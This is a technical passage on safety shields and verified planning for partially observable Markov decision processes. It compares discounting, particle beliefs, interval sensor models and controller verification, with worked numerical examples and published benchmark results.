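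*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that keeping a running total of the risks taken can't perfectly solve this problem, because the total also depends on what the agent would have done in situations that didn't arise. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the allowed risk is 1/2. A policy may choose the fatal action in one room but not in both. The shield has information only about the room the agent enters, so to keep the limit it must block the fatal action in at least one room. It therefore interferes with a policy that would choose the fatal action only in that room, even though that policy respects the limit. A shield designed for the worst case in the other room stays within the limit, but in experiments such shields permitted no more than a shield that allows only the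 safest actions. A shield designed for the best case loses the guarantee on the total.

A limit that applies only at the start can also permit avoidable failures later. If the whole mission may fail with probability 10%, the agent can deliberately crash after an observation that has a 10% chance of occurring, even when a safe action is available, and still stay within the limit. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that pathological behaviour of this general kind is common in policies with a single limit on expected cost, and adds a limit at every belief the agent can reach. For visible states and discounted costs, Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for limits on every continuation. Its policies can exceed each limit by up to $\delta$, but making the limits stricter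 by $\delta$, if that is still achievable, ensures that the original limits hold.

### Discounting works like a hidden horizon

With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a crash at step 100 has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. If the penalty for a crash is 1 and nothing else affects the score, a policy that is certain to crash at step 100 scores within 0.006 of a perfect policy. It scores better than a policy that takes a single 1% risk of crashing at step 1, whose expected discounted penalty is 0.0095.

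A discounted value does limit early harm. If the discounted cost of a crash is at most $u$, then

$$\Pr(\text{crash within } N \text{ steps})\le \frac{u}{\gamma^{N}}$$

because every crash in that period contributes at least $\gamma^N$. For $u=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.95$, this gives at most 0.2% for the first 10 steps and 17% for the first 100. From step 135 on, the bound is above 1 and excludes nothing.

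The best-known POMDP solvers rely on discounting to prove that they get close to the optimum. Point-based value iteration updates values only at a chosen set of beliefs. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) proves that the resulting error, for any given number of steps, is at most

$$\frac{(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\delta_B}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards for one step, and $\delta_B$ is the largest distance from any belief to the nearest chosen one, measured by summing the absolute differences in probability over all states. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\gamma=0.95$, the error can be up to 400 times $\delta_B$. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 with just two hidden states would require about 40,000 evenly spaced beliefs. The solver often does much better than this worst case. If its initial values are low enough, its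 results are always lower bounds on the discounted value.

Heuristic search value iteration, or HSVI, dates from 2004 and keeps a lower and an upper bound on the optimal value. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2012) describes how each trial follows the action with the highest upper bound and the observation that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty. If the program is interrupted, the policy it returns is worse than the best one by at most the current gap between the bounds at the initial belief. The gap may be larger at other beliefs.

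HSVI ends a trial at depth $t$ once the gap between its upper and lower bounds there is at most $\varepsilon\gamma^{-t}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed at the start. With $\gamma=0.95$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the tolerated gap exceeds 1 from step 90 on. If all the bounds lie between 0 and 1, HSVI never searches beyond that step, however dangerous the next one is. SARSOP, by Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee (2008), saves computation by concentrating on beliefs that good policies are likely to reach, but it also bounds discounted values.

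Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*, measured how much this matters. They gave SARSOP up to 900 seconds to find the best probability of reaching a target, with different discount factors. Grid-av 20 is a larger version of the grid problem mentioned earlier, and Refuel8 appears to be the medium Refuel task. The last row shows their own method, HSVI-RP, which doesn't discount:

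| Discount factor | Grid-av 20 | Refuel8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.028 to 0.049 | 0.184 |
| 0.999 | 0.709 to 0.721 | 0.438 to 0.439 |
| 0.99999 | 0.781 to 0.782 | 0.218 to 0.987 |
| $1-10^{-16}$ | 0 to 1 | 0.00 to 0.988 |
| none (HSVI-RP) | 0.782 to 0.783 | 0.445 to 0.446 |

Discounting can only reduce the probability, so the discounted lower bounds are still valid, but the discounted upper bounds can be too low. If the target in Grid-av 20 were a crash, a reader of the first row would put the highest possible risk at 5% when it is 78%. A discount factor very close to 1 removes most of this error, but the search may then not finish.

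### Heuristic search without discounting

Setting the discount factor to 1 breaks HSVI because the tolerated gap no longer grows with depth, so a trial can loop forever. One earlier solver stopped every trial at 200 steps, but Horák, Bošanský and Chatterjee point out in *Goal-HSVI* that no fixed limit is sound for all models, because a task may need more than 200 precisely timed steps.

Their algorithm, published in 2018, derives its depth limit from the model. It looks for the lowest expected cost of reaching a goal when every step costs at least $c_{\min}>0$. Choosing actions at random eventually reaches the goal, at an expected cost of at most $C$. A policy that often ran for $T$ steps would cost more than $C$, so among the policies worth considering, the chance of lasting that long is at most about $C/(T c_{\min})$. If $T$ is large enough, what happens after step $T$ hardly affects the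 result. With $C=100$, steps that cost at least 1 and the experiments' settings, which allow an error of 2, the limit is 24,600 steps. In practice, the program starts with a limit of one step and raises it gradually.

Horák and colleagues tested eight problems with a limit of 15 minutes, and six of them reached the limit. On a robot navigation task called Hallway 2, the bounds on the best expected cost were still 13.4 and 66.4. Because each step costs 1, the upper bound still guarantees that the policy reaches the goal with probability one, and that the chance it hasn't done so after 664 steps is at most 10%. Its average cost in 250,000 simulated runs was 29.2.

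These guarantees assume that the goal always remains reachable. If the agent can crash or reach a dead end, the program must first compute the safe actions for each support and search only among those, which requires the exponential computation on supports again. The argument for the depth limit also assumes that every step has a cost. When the aim is only to maximise the probability of success, as in version 2 of the two doors, listening has no cost and the argument fails.

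Ho and colleagues address that case with HSVI-RP, which merges identical beliefs into a graph, avoids repeating loops within a trial, and raises its depth limit when progress stalls. Its bounds are valid at every stage. The lower bound converges to the true value if some optimal policy needs only finite memory, but this theorem doesn't cover Version 2, which has no optimal policy. The upper bound may never converge.

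On Refuel8, HSVI-RP narrowed the answer to between 0.445 and 0.446 in 20 seconds, while the best earlier upper bound in the comparison was 0.509. On Drone 4-1, its range was still 0.884 to 0.957 after two hours. Other tools found better lower and upper bounds, 0.890 and 0.942, and one can combine these because both are sound. On the largest Refuel problem, HSVI-RP raised the lower bound from 0.204 to 0.328, but its upper bound was 0.999.

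To stop loops from keeping the upper bounds high, HSVI-RP periodically resets these bounds to the lower bounds, except at unexplored beliefs, and then raises them again by value iteration. The resulting values are upper bounds only once this iteration has converged. If an implementation stops because the changes have become small, the values can be too low, for the same reason as in the slow machine with one undecided state.

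### When the next action is due before the planner has finished

An agent in operation may have only a second for each decision. An anytime planner can return its best answer so far at any time, but that answer may be dangerous because the planner hasn't yet found what is wrong with it. It is safer to compute the allowed actions beforehand and let the planner choose only among them.

In *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs (Technical Report)*, Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues (2017) compute in advance which payoff an agent can still guarantee from each support, the set of states it might be in. They allow only actions that keep the guaranteed total above a threshold. In their example, a mining robot faces ore that is of one type with probability 0.9 and of another with probability 0.1, and using the wrong drilling mode is catastrophic. With a discount factor of 1/2, drilling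 at once for the likelier type has the highest expected payoff, 45, while using a sensor first gives 25 for certain. With a threshold of 5, the best policy tries a slow but safe drilling mode twice and then uses the sensor, which gives an expected payoff of 37 and a worst-case payoff of 6.25. The guarantee also holds if the program uses lower bounds on the payoffs it can guarantee instead of exact values.

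If the planner runs out of time, the robot takes the best allowed action found so far. Any allowed action can serve as the default, and one always exists if the region is deadlock-free. The program only has to update the support and look up the allowed actions before the deadline.

When the model is too large to compute a shield in advance, the shield can be computed during operation. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) do this between decisions in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. While a service robot drives along a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of a collision within $k$ steps for each action at the next junction, considering every way other agents might move in the meantime. The states of the robot and the other agents are visible.

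Könighofer and colleagues give no upper limit on the computing time, so the robot may reach the junction before the shield has finished. They therefore require an alternative such as waiting, which must be safe for as long as the computation might take, whatever the other agents do. A robot in an empty corridor can stop, but an aircraft can't. Letting the unchecked action through would be a poor alternative, because in most of their experiments with the game Snake, agents trained with a shield behaved less safely without it than agents that had never had one.

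Even when this shield answers in time, it doesn't always protect the agent. It compares each action's risk with that of the safest one available, so it always allows at least one action. In the one-way passage, it would allow the agent to walk all the way to the crash. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a $k$ larger than the number of steps between neighbouring decision points, but this rule of thumb doesn't ensure that the agent ends up in a safe set.

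### Keeping a way back

Model predictive shielding does ensure this. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, pairs a learned policy with a backup policy, such as one that brings a running robot to a standstill. Before each step the program does the following:

1. Predict the state that the learned policy's action would lead to.
2. Simulate the backup policy from there for up to $N$ steps.
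3. If the simulation reaches a set in which the backup can keep the robot safe forever, without any harm on the way, take the learned action.
4. Otherwise, take the backup policy's action from the current state.

The robot starts in the safe set, and the program accepts a learned action only if the backup still works afterwards, so the robot can always switch to the backup. The learned policy can be anything, including a neural network that nobody has analysed. *Recovery-based shielding*, a 2026 variant for systems whose dynamics the program has to learn, also pairs a learned policy with a backup, but it assumes that someone supplies a suitable backup controller and its safe set.

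If the simulation runs out of time, Bastani's program treats the check as failed and uses the backup. This is safe because an earlier check, or the choice of starting state, has already established that the backup works from the current state. The program only needs to be able to compute the backup's next action before the deadline. Treating a time-out as success could make the program approve an unsafe action rather than needlessly reject a safe one.

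Bastani assumes that the robot sees its state and that its actions have predictable results. Under partial observability, a single backup policy has to work from every state in the support. Choosing a separate backup for each state would again make {L,R} look safe at the two doors. In version 1, listening is a valid backup for avoiding a crash. When actions and observations are random, the program also has to follow the backup through every possible outcome, because one simulated run covers only one of them.

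## Can sampled beliefs stand in for exact ones?

A program needs the agent's current support to use a shield, but planners usually don't compute it in large problems. They keep a few thousand sampled states, called particles, instead of the full belief. POMCP, the planner in the room-by-room experiments, simulates the chosen action from sampled states and keeps the results whose simulated observation matches the real one. David Silver and Joel Veness published POMCP in 2010 and designed it to work with only a simulator, without a list of states and probabilities.

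Sampled beliefs often work well for maximising average reward, because a state missing from the sample is usually too unlikely to change the average much. But they are risky for a shield. If the simulator is correct, a sample can omit possible states but can't add impossible ones, so the sampled support is an under-approximation of the true one, and the shield may allow actions that it would block if it used the exact support.

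### A state that the sample misses

Take version 1 of the two doors, where listening sometimes reveals the state, and suppose the agent's belief is 0.9999 on L and 0.0001 on R. The support is {L,R}, so the shield should allow only listening. If the program draws 10,000 independent samples from this belief, the probability that none of them is R is

$$(1-10^{-4})^{10{,}000}\approx 0.37$$

The sampled support is then {L}, and the shield allows the left door.

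An agent that opens the left door whenever the shield allows it will crash if the sample misses R and the state is R. The probability of such a crash is 0.0001 × 0.37, or about 3.7 in 100,000. Without a shield, it would be 10 in 100,000. The shield should have removed all of this risk, but it removes only 63% of it. Over 1,000 such missions, the probability of at least one crash is 3.6%.

With 10,000 samples, a state with probability 0.0001 has close to the highest risk of being the true state and missing from the sample. The sample misses rarer states more often, but they are also less likely to be the true state. With $N$ samples, the risk for a single state never exceeds about $1/(eN)$, where $e\approx2.718$. The risks add up across states, though. If 1,000 different states each have probability 0.0001, the sample misses about 368 of them, and the true state is one of those with probability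 3.7%.

All this assumes fresh, independent samples from the exact belief. The program usually derives each set of particles from the previous one, so a state missing from one set may never reappear. In version 2, where each answer is correct 85% of the time, suppose the exact belief initially gives R a probability of 0.0001 and the sample contains only L. If the agent hears "right" seven times in a row, the exact probability of R rises to 95%. Every particle is still L, because "right" is a possible answer in L and some particles survive each update.

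### How large is "sufficiently large"?

Sheng and colleagues check their shields against POMCP's particles. They acknowledge that these particles might omit unsafe states, but say that "with a sufficiently large particle set" the resulting policy can offer safety guarantees.

For one state of probability $p$, the number of independent samples that keeps the chance of missing it below $\delta$ is about

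$$N\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}$$

With $p=0.0001$ and $\delta$ at one in a million, this is about 138,000 samples, or nearly 14 times the 10,000 initial particles in their experiments. No finite number of samples brings the chance down to zero. A fixed number also won't suffice at every step, because a possible state can keep getting less likely. In version 2, each further answer that favours L multiplies the required number by almost 17/3. The statement is therefore reasonable if it means a high probability over a limited number of steps, with a known lower limit on the probabilities that matter, but it can't support the almost-sure specification that the shield is meant to enforce.

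The program also samples what each action could lead to. In the paper's example, the robot may be in the second or third cell of the top row, and moving east from the third cell hits an obstacle with probability 0.2. If the program draws one successor for each of these cells, it misses the obstacle with probability 0.8, even though the particles include every possible current state. With ten particles in the third cell, the probability of missing the obstacle is still about 0.11.

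Sheng and colleagues' other variant also checks the shield during the planner's simulations. They conclude that its policy is safe because the shield allowed the chosen action in those simulations, but this means only that no simulated outcome so far broke the rule.

### Tracking the exact support as well

To fix this, the planner uses particles to estimate rewards, while a separate routine updates the exact support from the model's graph. The shield relies only on the exact support, so if the particles miss a state, the agent may choose a worse action among the allowed ones but can't choose a forbidden one.

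Computing exact supports should add little run time. The largest model in Sheng and colleagues' experiments has 1.2 million states and 18 million transitions. Storing a support at one bit per state takes 150 kilobytes, and examining every action requires at most one pass through the transitions. That should take a fraction of a second, and the planner was already spending more than a second on each step. The program needs exact supports only for the agent's real next action. Computing them throughout 40,000 simulations would take far longer, and it isn't needed because those simulations affect only the estimated rewards.

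The routine needs the graph, which a black-box simulator doesn't provide. If the support is too large to track exactly, the program can keep a larger set that certainly contains it, such as a range for each coordinate of a robot's position. This is safe because every nonempty subset of a winning support is also winning, but the shield may block more actions.

### When every reading is possible in every state

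Exact supports are of little use if the sensor can mistake almost any state for any other. William Scarbro and Ravi Mangal study this problem in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. In one of their tasks, TaxiNet, an aircraft must follow the centre line of a runway, and a neural network estimates its position from camera images. The network's errors leave so many states possible that the support-based shield has an empty winning region. Such a shield treats a state with probability 0.0001 the same as one with probability 0.49.

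Telling them apart requires the sensor's error rates, which Scarbro and Mangal estimate from labelled data, assuming that the transition probabilities are known exactly. For each true state and each possible output of the network, they count how often that output occurred and calculate a range for its probability using the standard Clopper–Pearson method. If an output never occurred in 100 images of a state, the 95% interval for its probability extends from 0 to 3.6%.

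All the intervals have to be right at once. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is wrong is no more than the sum of the individual chances. TaxiNet has 16 states and 16 outputs, so there are 256 intervals. For 95% confidence in all of them, each may fail with a probability of only about 0.0002, which raises the limit for the output that never occurred to about 9%. If each interval had only 95% confidence, the union bound would guarantee nothing about the whole set. The experiments use a significance level of 0.05, which has to be the total across all intervals for the theorem to apply with 95% confidence.

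### An envelope around the possible beliefs

When probabilities are given as ranges, Bayes' rule produces a set of possible beliefs instead of one. The number of corners of that set can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Scarbro and Mangal therefore enclose it in a simpler set, defined by a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state.

In their worked example, there are two states that don't change, and the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor's output has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1, and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. The new probability of state 1 is lowest if it started at 0.4 and the output was as unlikely as possible in state 1 and as likely as possible in state 2:

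$$\frac{0.4\times0.7}{0.4\times0.7+0.6\times0.4}=\frac{7}{13}\approx0.538$$

The opposite choices give the upper limit:

$$\frac{0.6\times0.9}{0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.2}=\frac{27}{31}\approx0.871$$

Suppose an action is safe only in state 1, and the shield requires it to be safe with probability at least 0.6. The shield blocks the action because the lower limit on the probability of state 1 is 7/13, or about 0.54. A program that used the midpoint of every range would calculate 0.727 and allow it.

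With more states, the program finds each limit by solving a linear program, which maximises or minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Bayes' rule isn't linear, because it multiplies two unknowns, the probability of a state and the probability of the output in that state, and then divides by the total probability of the output. The program replaces the product with linear inequalities that every true value satisfies, though some false values may satisfy them too. A change of variables removes the division without approximation. The inequalities can only enlarge the envelope, so it always contains every belief that the ranges allow.

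The new shield decides which actions to allow by using an ordinary shield, designed for an agent that sees the state. For each action, another linear program finds the lowest probability, over all beliefs in the envelope, that the ordinary shield allows the action in the true state. The new shield allows the action only if this probability is at least a threshold $\beta$.

The new shield can block every action. For example, if the agent can't listen at the two doors and each has an even chance of being safe, any threshold above 1/2 blocks both.

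### Two layers of guarantee

The basic theorem is conditional. If the sensor's true error rates lie within the ranges, then the ordinary shield would allow each admitted action in the true state with probability at least $\beta$. Let $\gamma$ be the lowest probability that an action allowed by the ordinary shield keeps the true state in a chosen safe set for one more step. A further theorem covers $H$ steps:

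$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big[\Pr_{\text{run}}\big[\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}\big]\ge(\beta\gamma)^H\Big]\ge\lambda$$

The outer probability is over the sample of labelled images, which yields ranges that contain the true error rates with probability at least $\lambda$. The inner probability is over what happens in a run once the shield exists.

In all of Scarbro and Mangal's tasks, $\gamma$ is 1, so the inner bound is $\beta^H$. For TaxiNet, with 20 steps, the bound is 0.36 when $\beta=0.95$ and 0.04 when $\beta=0.85$. Certifying 99% safety over 20 steps would require a threshold $\beta$ of about 0.9995, and the highest they tested was 0.95.

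The theorem also assumes that the shield always leaves the agent an action. In the experiments, a run in which the shield blocks every action counts as "stuck" rather than failed, which is fair only if the agent can safely stop where it is.

### Envelope or sampled beliefs?

Scarbro and Mangal compared the envelope with a sampling variant that takes less computation. It keeps up to 500 possible beliefs and tries 100 combinations of sensor probabilities at each step. Like particles, these samples can miss the worst case. In the two-state example, if the worst sampled combination were 0.45, 0.75 and 0.35 instead of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4, the lower limit would be 0.64, and the shield would wrongly allow the action at a threshold of 0.6.

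They also tested a shield with a single belief, calculated from the best estimates of the sensor's error rates, and the support shield of Carr and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed and the percentage that got stuck, in 200 runs each. The sensor's error rates in these runs were random choices within the ranges. Each shield with a threshold uses the one at which it failed least:

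| Task | States / outputs | Envelope | Sampled beliefs | Single belief | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 16 / 16 | 25.5 failed, 21.5 stuck | 26.5, 26.5 | 35.5, 15.5 | 9, 91 |
| Obstacle | 50 / 3 | 5.5, 80.5 | 8.5, 86 | 16, 52.5 | 1, 99 |
| CartPole | 82 / 82 | infeasible | 0.5, 0 | 1.5, 0 | 1.5, 0 |
| Refuel | 344 / 29 | infeasible | 0, 100 | 0, 84 | infeasible |

On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, the output nearly identifies the state, and all the feasible shields do well. Obstacle has only three outputs for 50 states, and every shield that keeps failures low leaves most runs stuck. On Refuel, the sampled variant never failed but never completed a run. A much simpler shield that uses only the latest output, with a threshold of 0.5, completed 97% of Refuel runs and failed in the other 3%.

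These results are only weak evidence that the envelope is safer in practice than sampled beliefs. On TaxiNet, the 95% confidence intervals for the two failure rates overlap, at 20–32% and 21–33%. When Scarbro and Mangal searched within the ranges for error rates that caused as many failures as possible, the envelope failed in 27% of runs and the sampled variant in 34.5%, but those intervals also overlap. They chose the error rates to make the envelope fail, so the test didn't favour it. The main difference is that only the envelope has a proof.

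The support shield's 9% failure rate on TaxiNet is odd, because a shield with an empty winning region should allow no action. A plausible explanation for its occasional failures on the other tasks is that Scarbro and Mangal built its graph from the estimated error rates, which can rule out an output that the ranges still allow.

On TaxiNet, one decision took an average of 83 milliseconds with the envelope, 21 milliseconds with sampled beliefs and less than 0.01 milliseconds with a single belief. The envelope became infeasible on CartPole, which has 82 states. Sampled beliefs still worked on Refuel, taking 384 milliseconds per decision.

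The envelope can also be too cautious. On TaxiNet, its lowest safety probability for an action was on average 0.05 below the lowest one found by sampling under the same assumptions. The exact value lies between the two. At a threshold of 0.95, the shield tolerates a risk of only 0.05, so a gap of that size can easily determine whether the agent may act.

### What the probability is about

A "95% guarantee" may refer to the training data, the random numbers a planner draws, or the runs, and extra computing time helps differently in each case.

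If the probability concerns training data, a faster computer doesn't help. With $\lambda=0.95$, up to one data set in twenty may produce ranges that miss the true error rates, and the ranges alone don't show whether this has happened. Every aircraft with a shield built from such ranges would share the fault on every run. More labelled images narrow the ranges at the same confidence, but they don't help if the images no longer represent what the camera sees, for example because the lens is dirty.

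A statistical guarantee can also depend on how well the data match the states the agent visits. Conformal prediction, another statistical method, gives the controller a set of labels that contains the true one with a stated probability. That probability is an average over situations like those in the calibration data, so it may not hold if the controller steers the aircraft into positions that were rare in that data. Scarbro and Mangal avoid this problem by estimating error rates separately for each state. In a comparison on simulated images, a conformal shield at its highest confidence setting failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the envelope failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%.

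If the probability concerns a planner's own random samples, more computing time reduces the risk but never removes it. The claim that the envelope contains every belief the ranges allow, however, is logical and has no probability attached. It holds even for a crude envelope, though more computing time could produce a more detailed one, which would let the shield permit more actions.

### Error bounds for planning with particles

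Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*, prove a guarantee that depends on a planner's samples. They replace the exact belief with $C$ weighted particles and treat each collection of particles as a state in a new, fully observable model. With enough particles, the best expected reward after each action is, with high probability, nearly the same in both models. The number of particles required doesn't depend directly on the number of states or observations.

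For an accuracy parameter $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, it is enough that $C$ is at least the larger of

$$\left(\frac{4V_{\max}d}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{64V_{\max}^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(D\ln\frac{24\,|A|^{(D+1)/D}\,V_{\max}^2D}{\varepsilon^2}+\ln\frac1\delta\right)$$

Here $D$ is the number of steps, $|A|$ the number of actions and $V_{\max}$ the largest possible total reward. The values in the two models then differ by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is now the discount factor.

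With three actions, ten steps, a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, $V_{\max}=20$. Keeping the difference below 1 with 99% probability then requires about 8.4 billion particles by this formula. Raising the confidence by reducing $\delta$ from 1% to one in a million adds only about 4% to the number of particles, but making the error ten times smaller multiplies it by more than a hundred.

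The quantity $d$ measures how much more likely a series of observations can be along one sequence of states than it is on average. In version 2 at even odds, $d$ is below 2. But if R starts with a probability of 0.0001, a series of "right" answers is almost 10,000 times as likely in R as on average. The first expression then requires about $10^{15}$ particles. If $d$ has no finite limit, the theorem doesn't apply.

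The bound is a worst case, and Lim and colleagues report that modest numbers of particles often work well. Their guarantee for an agent that acts on these plans also assumes that its real belief is updated exactly between decisions, but their experiments used another particle filter for those updates. Even if the theorem applied perfectly, it wouldn't fix the shield. If a crash carries a penalty of 1, overlooking a state with probability 0.0001 changes the value of opening a door by at most 0.0001, which is far too small a change for an error bound of this size to rule out.

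### Keeping count of what was left out

Some planners can sample and still give bounds that are certain. The planner in *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Barenboim and Indelman, 2023) keeps only some of the states and observations, without rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. The shortfall from one is exactly the probability of everything left out, and the planner bounds the value by assigning that part the worst or best possible reward.

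Let $\bar V$ be the expected reward from the runs that the planner explored, and $m_t$ the probability that a run leaves the explored part at step $t$. For any policy,

$$\bar V+\sum_t m_t V_{\min,t}\;\le\;V\;\le\;\bar V+\sum_t m_t V_{\max,t}$$

where $V_{\min,t}$ and $V_{\max,t}$ are the lowest and highest total rewards possible from step $t$ on. This is the same idea as a belief cut-off, applied to individual runs.

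Suppose the belief assigns probability 0.9999 to L, and the planner samples only L and considers opening the left door. A plain particle planner would calculate a success probability of 1. Accounting for the missing 0.0001 gives bounds of 0.9999 and 1 on the probability of success.

The bounds tighten as the planner explores more. In version 2 at even odds, one policy is to listen once and then open the door named in the answer. If the planner has explored only state L with the answer "left", which has probability 0.425 and leads to success, the bounds are 0.425 and 1. Adding state R with the answer "right" raises the lower bound to 0.85. Once the planner adds the two wrong answers, both bounds are 0.85.

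The bounds hold however the planner picks what to explore, so a biased sample makes them looser but not wrong. The planner can also rule out an action with certainty once that action's upper bound falls below another action's lower bound. If only one action is left, it is optimal and planning can stop, even if much of the tree is unexplored. But when the planner leaves out states as well as observations, the bounds hold only for the agent's current situation, not for later points in the tree.

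The planner has to know the actual probabilities, because samples from a simulator don't show how much probability they missed. It also needs bounded rewards and either a limited horizon or discounting. Even then, the bounds can be too loose to be useful. If an action can produce a million equally likely observations, 10,000 simulations cover at most 1% of the probability, and the bounds have to assume extreme values for the other 99%. Covering 90% of the outcomes at each step leaves only 21% covered after 15 steps.

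In Barenboim and Indelman's experiments, choosing actions by these bounds had mixed results. Over 15 steps of the tiger problem, a version of POMCP that used the bounds throughout averaged a reward of 1.5, compared with −5.6 for ordinary POMCP. On a navigation task it did worse, with 61 against 68. On Laser Tag, a much larger problem, using the bounds to choose the final action made no clear difference.

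These bounds on expected reward can also serve as safety bounds. If a run earns 1 for avoiding every crash and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is the probability of staying safe within the horizon. The bounds are poorly suited to proving that this probability is exactly 1, since a single unexplored run of probability $10^{-12}$ keeps the lower bound below 1. Tracking belief supports works better for that, because it merges all the histories that leave the same states possible.

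*Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Massas and Indelman, 2026) extends the method to models with uncertain transition probabilities. The planner assumes the worst model in a given set, so the missing probability is no longer fixed. If an unexplored outcome has an estimated probability of 1% but the set allows up to 5%, the planner must account for 5%. The bounds still tighten as it explores more outcomes, and they still hold whenever it stops. The result assumes that the agent sees the state, so it doesn't cover uncertain sensors like the one in TaxiNet.

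## Can an unproved search be followed by an exact check?

A sampling planner can overlook a dangerous state, but this does little harm if the planner only proposes a policy and a separate program proves that the policy is good enough. The search can use samples, rules of thumb and time limits freely, because a bad proposal fails the check. Similarly, Pan and colleagues' program guesses what the agent should remember and then proves that this is enough.

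### Why checking is easier than finding

A finite-state controller has a fixed set of memory nodes. In node $n$, after observation $z$, it takes action $\gamma(n,z)$ and moves to node $\delta(n,z)$. Once the controller is fixed, the agent has no choices left, so each pair of a state and a node determines the probabilities of the next pair:

$$\Pr\big((s',n')\mid(s,n)\big)=\begin{cases}P\big(s'\mid s,\gamma(n,z)\big)&\text{if } n'=\delta(n,z)\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

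Here $z$ is the observation in state $s$. The result is an ordinary Markov chain whose size is at most the number of states times the number of nodes. A graph search finds the pairs from which no crash is possible. The crash risks of the other pairs are the unique solution of a linear system with one equation per pair, which a program can solve in polynomial time. If the specification is almost-sure, the graph search is enough. The check doesn't have to list supports or beliefs.

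Finding a controller is much harder because there are so many. With $|A|$ actions, $|Z|$ observations and $k$ nodes, there are

$$(k\,|A|)^{k|Z|}$$

ways to fill in $\gamma$ and $\delta$. For four actions and six observations, that makes 69 billion controllers with two nodes and $2.7\times10^{19}$ with three. Deciding whether one of them meets a specification is NP-complete, as *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) explains.

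### Checking two controllers for the two doors

In version 2 of the two doors, each answer is correct with probability 0.85. Controller A listens until it hears the same answer twice in a row and then opens that door. It needs three nodes, for "no answer yet", "last answer left" and "last answer right". Pairing each node with each of the two hidden states gives six pairs in which the agent is still listening, and the goal and the crash are added to these.

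By symmetry, it is enough to consider state L. Let $c_0$, $c_\ell$ and $c_r$ be the crash risks in the three nodes. Then

$$c_0=0.85\,c_\ell+0.15\,c_r,\qquad c_\ell=0.15\,c_r,\qquad c_r=0.85\,c_\ell+0.15$$

The solution is $c_0\approx0.048$, so controller A fails if the risk has to be below 4%.

Controller B also has three nodes, but they record whether left is one answer ahead, right is one ahead, or the two are level. It opens a door once one side leads by two. Its equations give a risk of 3.0%, so it passes. The check is the same whether an engineer, a neural network or a series of coin tosses produced the controllers.

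When a controller fails, a model checker can also return a counterexample, a set of crashing runs whose total probability exceeds the limit. In state L, controller A crashes after "right, right" with probability 0.0225 and after "left, right, right" with probability 0.0191. Together with their mirror images in R, these runs already bring the risk to 4.2%. Any policy that meets the 4% limit must therefore act differently from controller A somewhere along these runs.

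### Ruling out many controllers at once

*Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2022) describes how PAYNT, a tool for finding controllers, avoids checking candidates one by one. For a whole family of controllers, PAYNT solves an easier problem in which the action may also depend on the hidden state. The best success probability in that problem is an upper bound for every controller in the family. If this bound is below the required threshold, PAYNT can discard the whole family.

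Suppose the agent can't listen at the two doors and has to succeed with probability at least 0.6. The two deterministic one-node controllers are "open left" and "open right". In the easier problem, the agent opens left in L and right in R, which succeeds with probability 1 but corresponds to no real controller. PAYNT splits the family at the choice that caused this inconsistency. Each half contains one controller, which succeeds with probability 1/2, so PAYNT discards both halves. This proves that no deterministic one-node controller meets the requirement. PAYNT can also identify the choices that made a candidate fail and discard every other controller that shares them.

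In one small example, PAYNT searched a space of about 20 billion three-node controllers using 545 model-checking queries. It found the best one after 105 queries and used the other 440 to prove that no three-node controller is better. That proof doesn't cover four-node controllers. PAYNT also has a faster mode that drops some options without proof, so exhausting the search in that mode doesn't prove that the result is the best three-node controller.

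### Combining controller search with belief exploration

PAYNT has trouble with tasks that need a lot of memory, while belief exploration has trouble when it must cut off too early. In *Search and Explore*, Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2023) combine the two in a tool called SAYNT, which alternates between 60 seconds of controller search and 10 seconds of belief exploration in Storm.

At each cut-off belief, Storm uses PAYNT's best controller as the fixed policy, starting it in the node that gives the highest success probability for that belief. This is valid because the choice of node doesn't depend on the hidden state. Storm then produces a larger controller that has one node for each explored belief and switches to PAYNT's controller at a cut-off. PAYNT first searches only controllers that use the actions Storm's controller used after each observation. This may exclude the best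 controller, so PAYNT searches the full family afterwards.

With a limit of 15 minutes, the tools found controllers with these success probabilities:

| Task | States | PAYNT alone | Storm alone | SAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel-06 | 208 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Refuel-08 | 470 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Refuel-20 | 6,834 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Drone 4-1 | 1,226 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Drone 4-2 | 1,226 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

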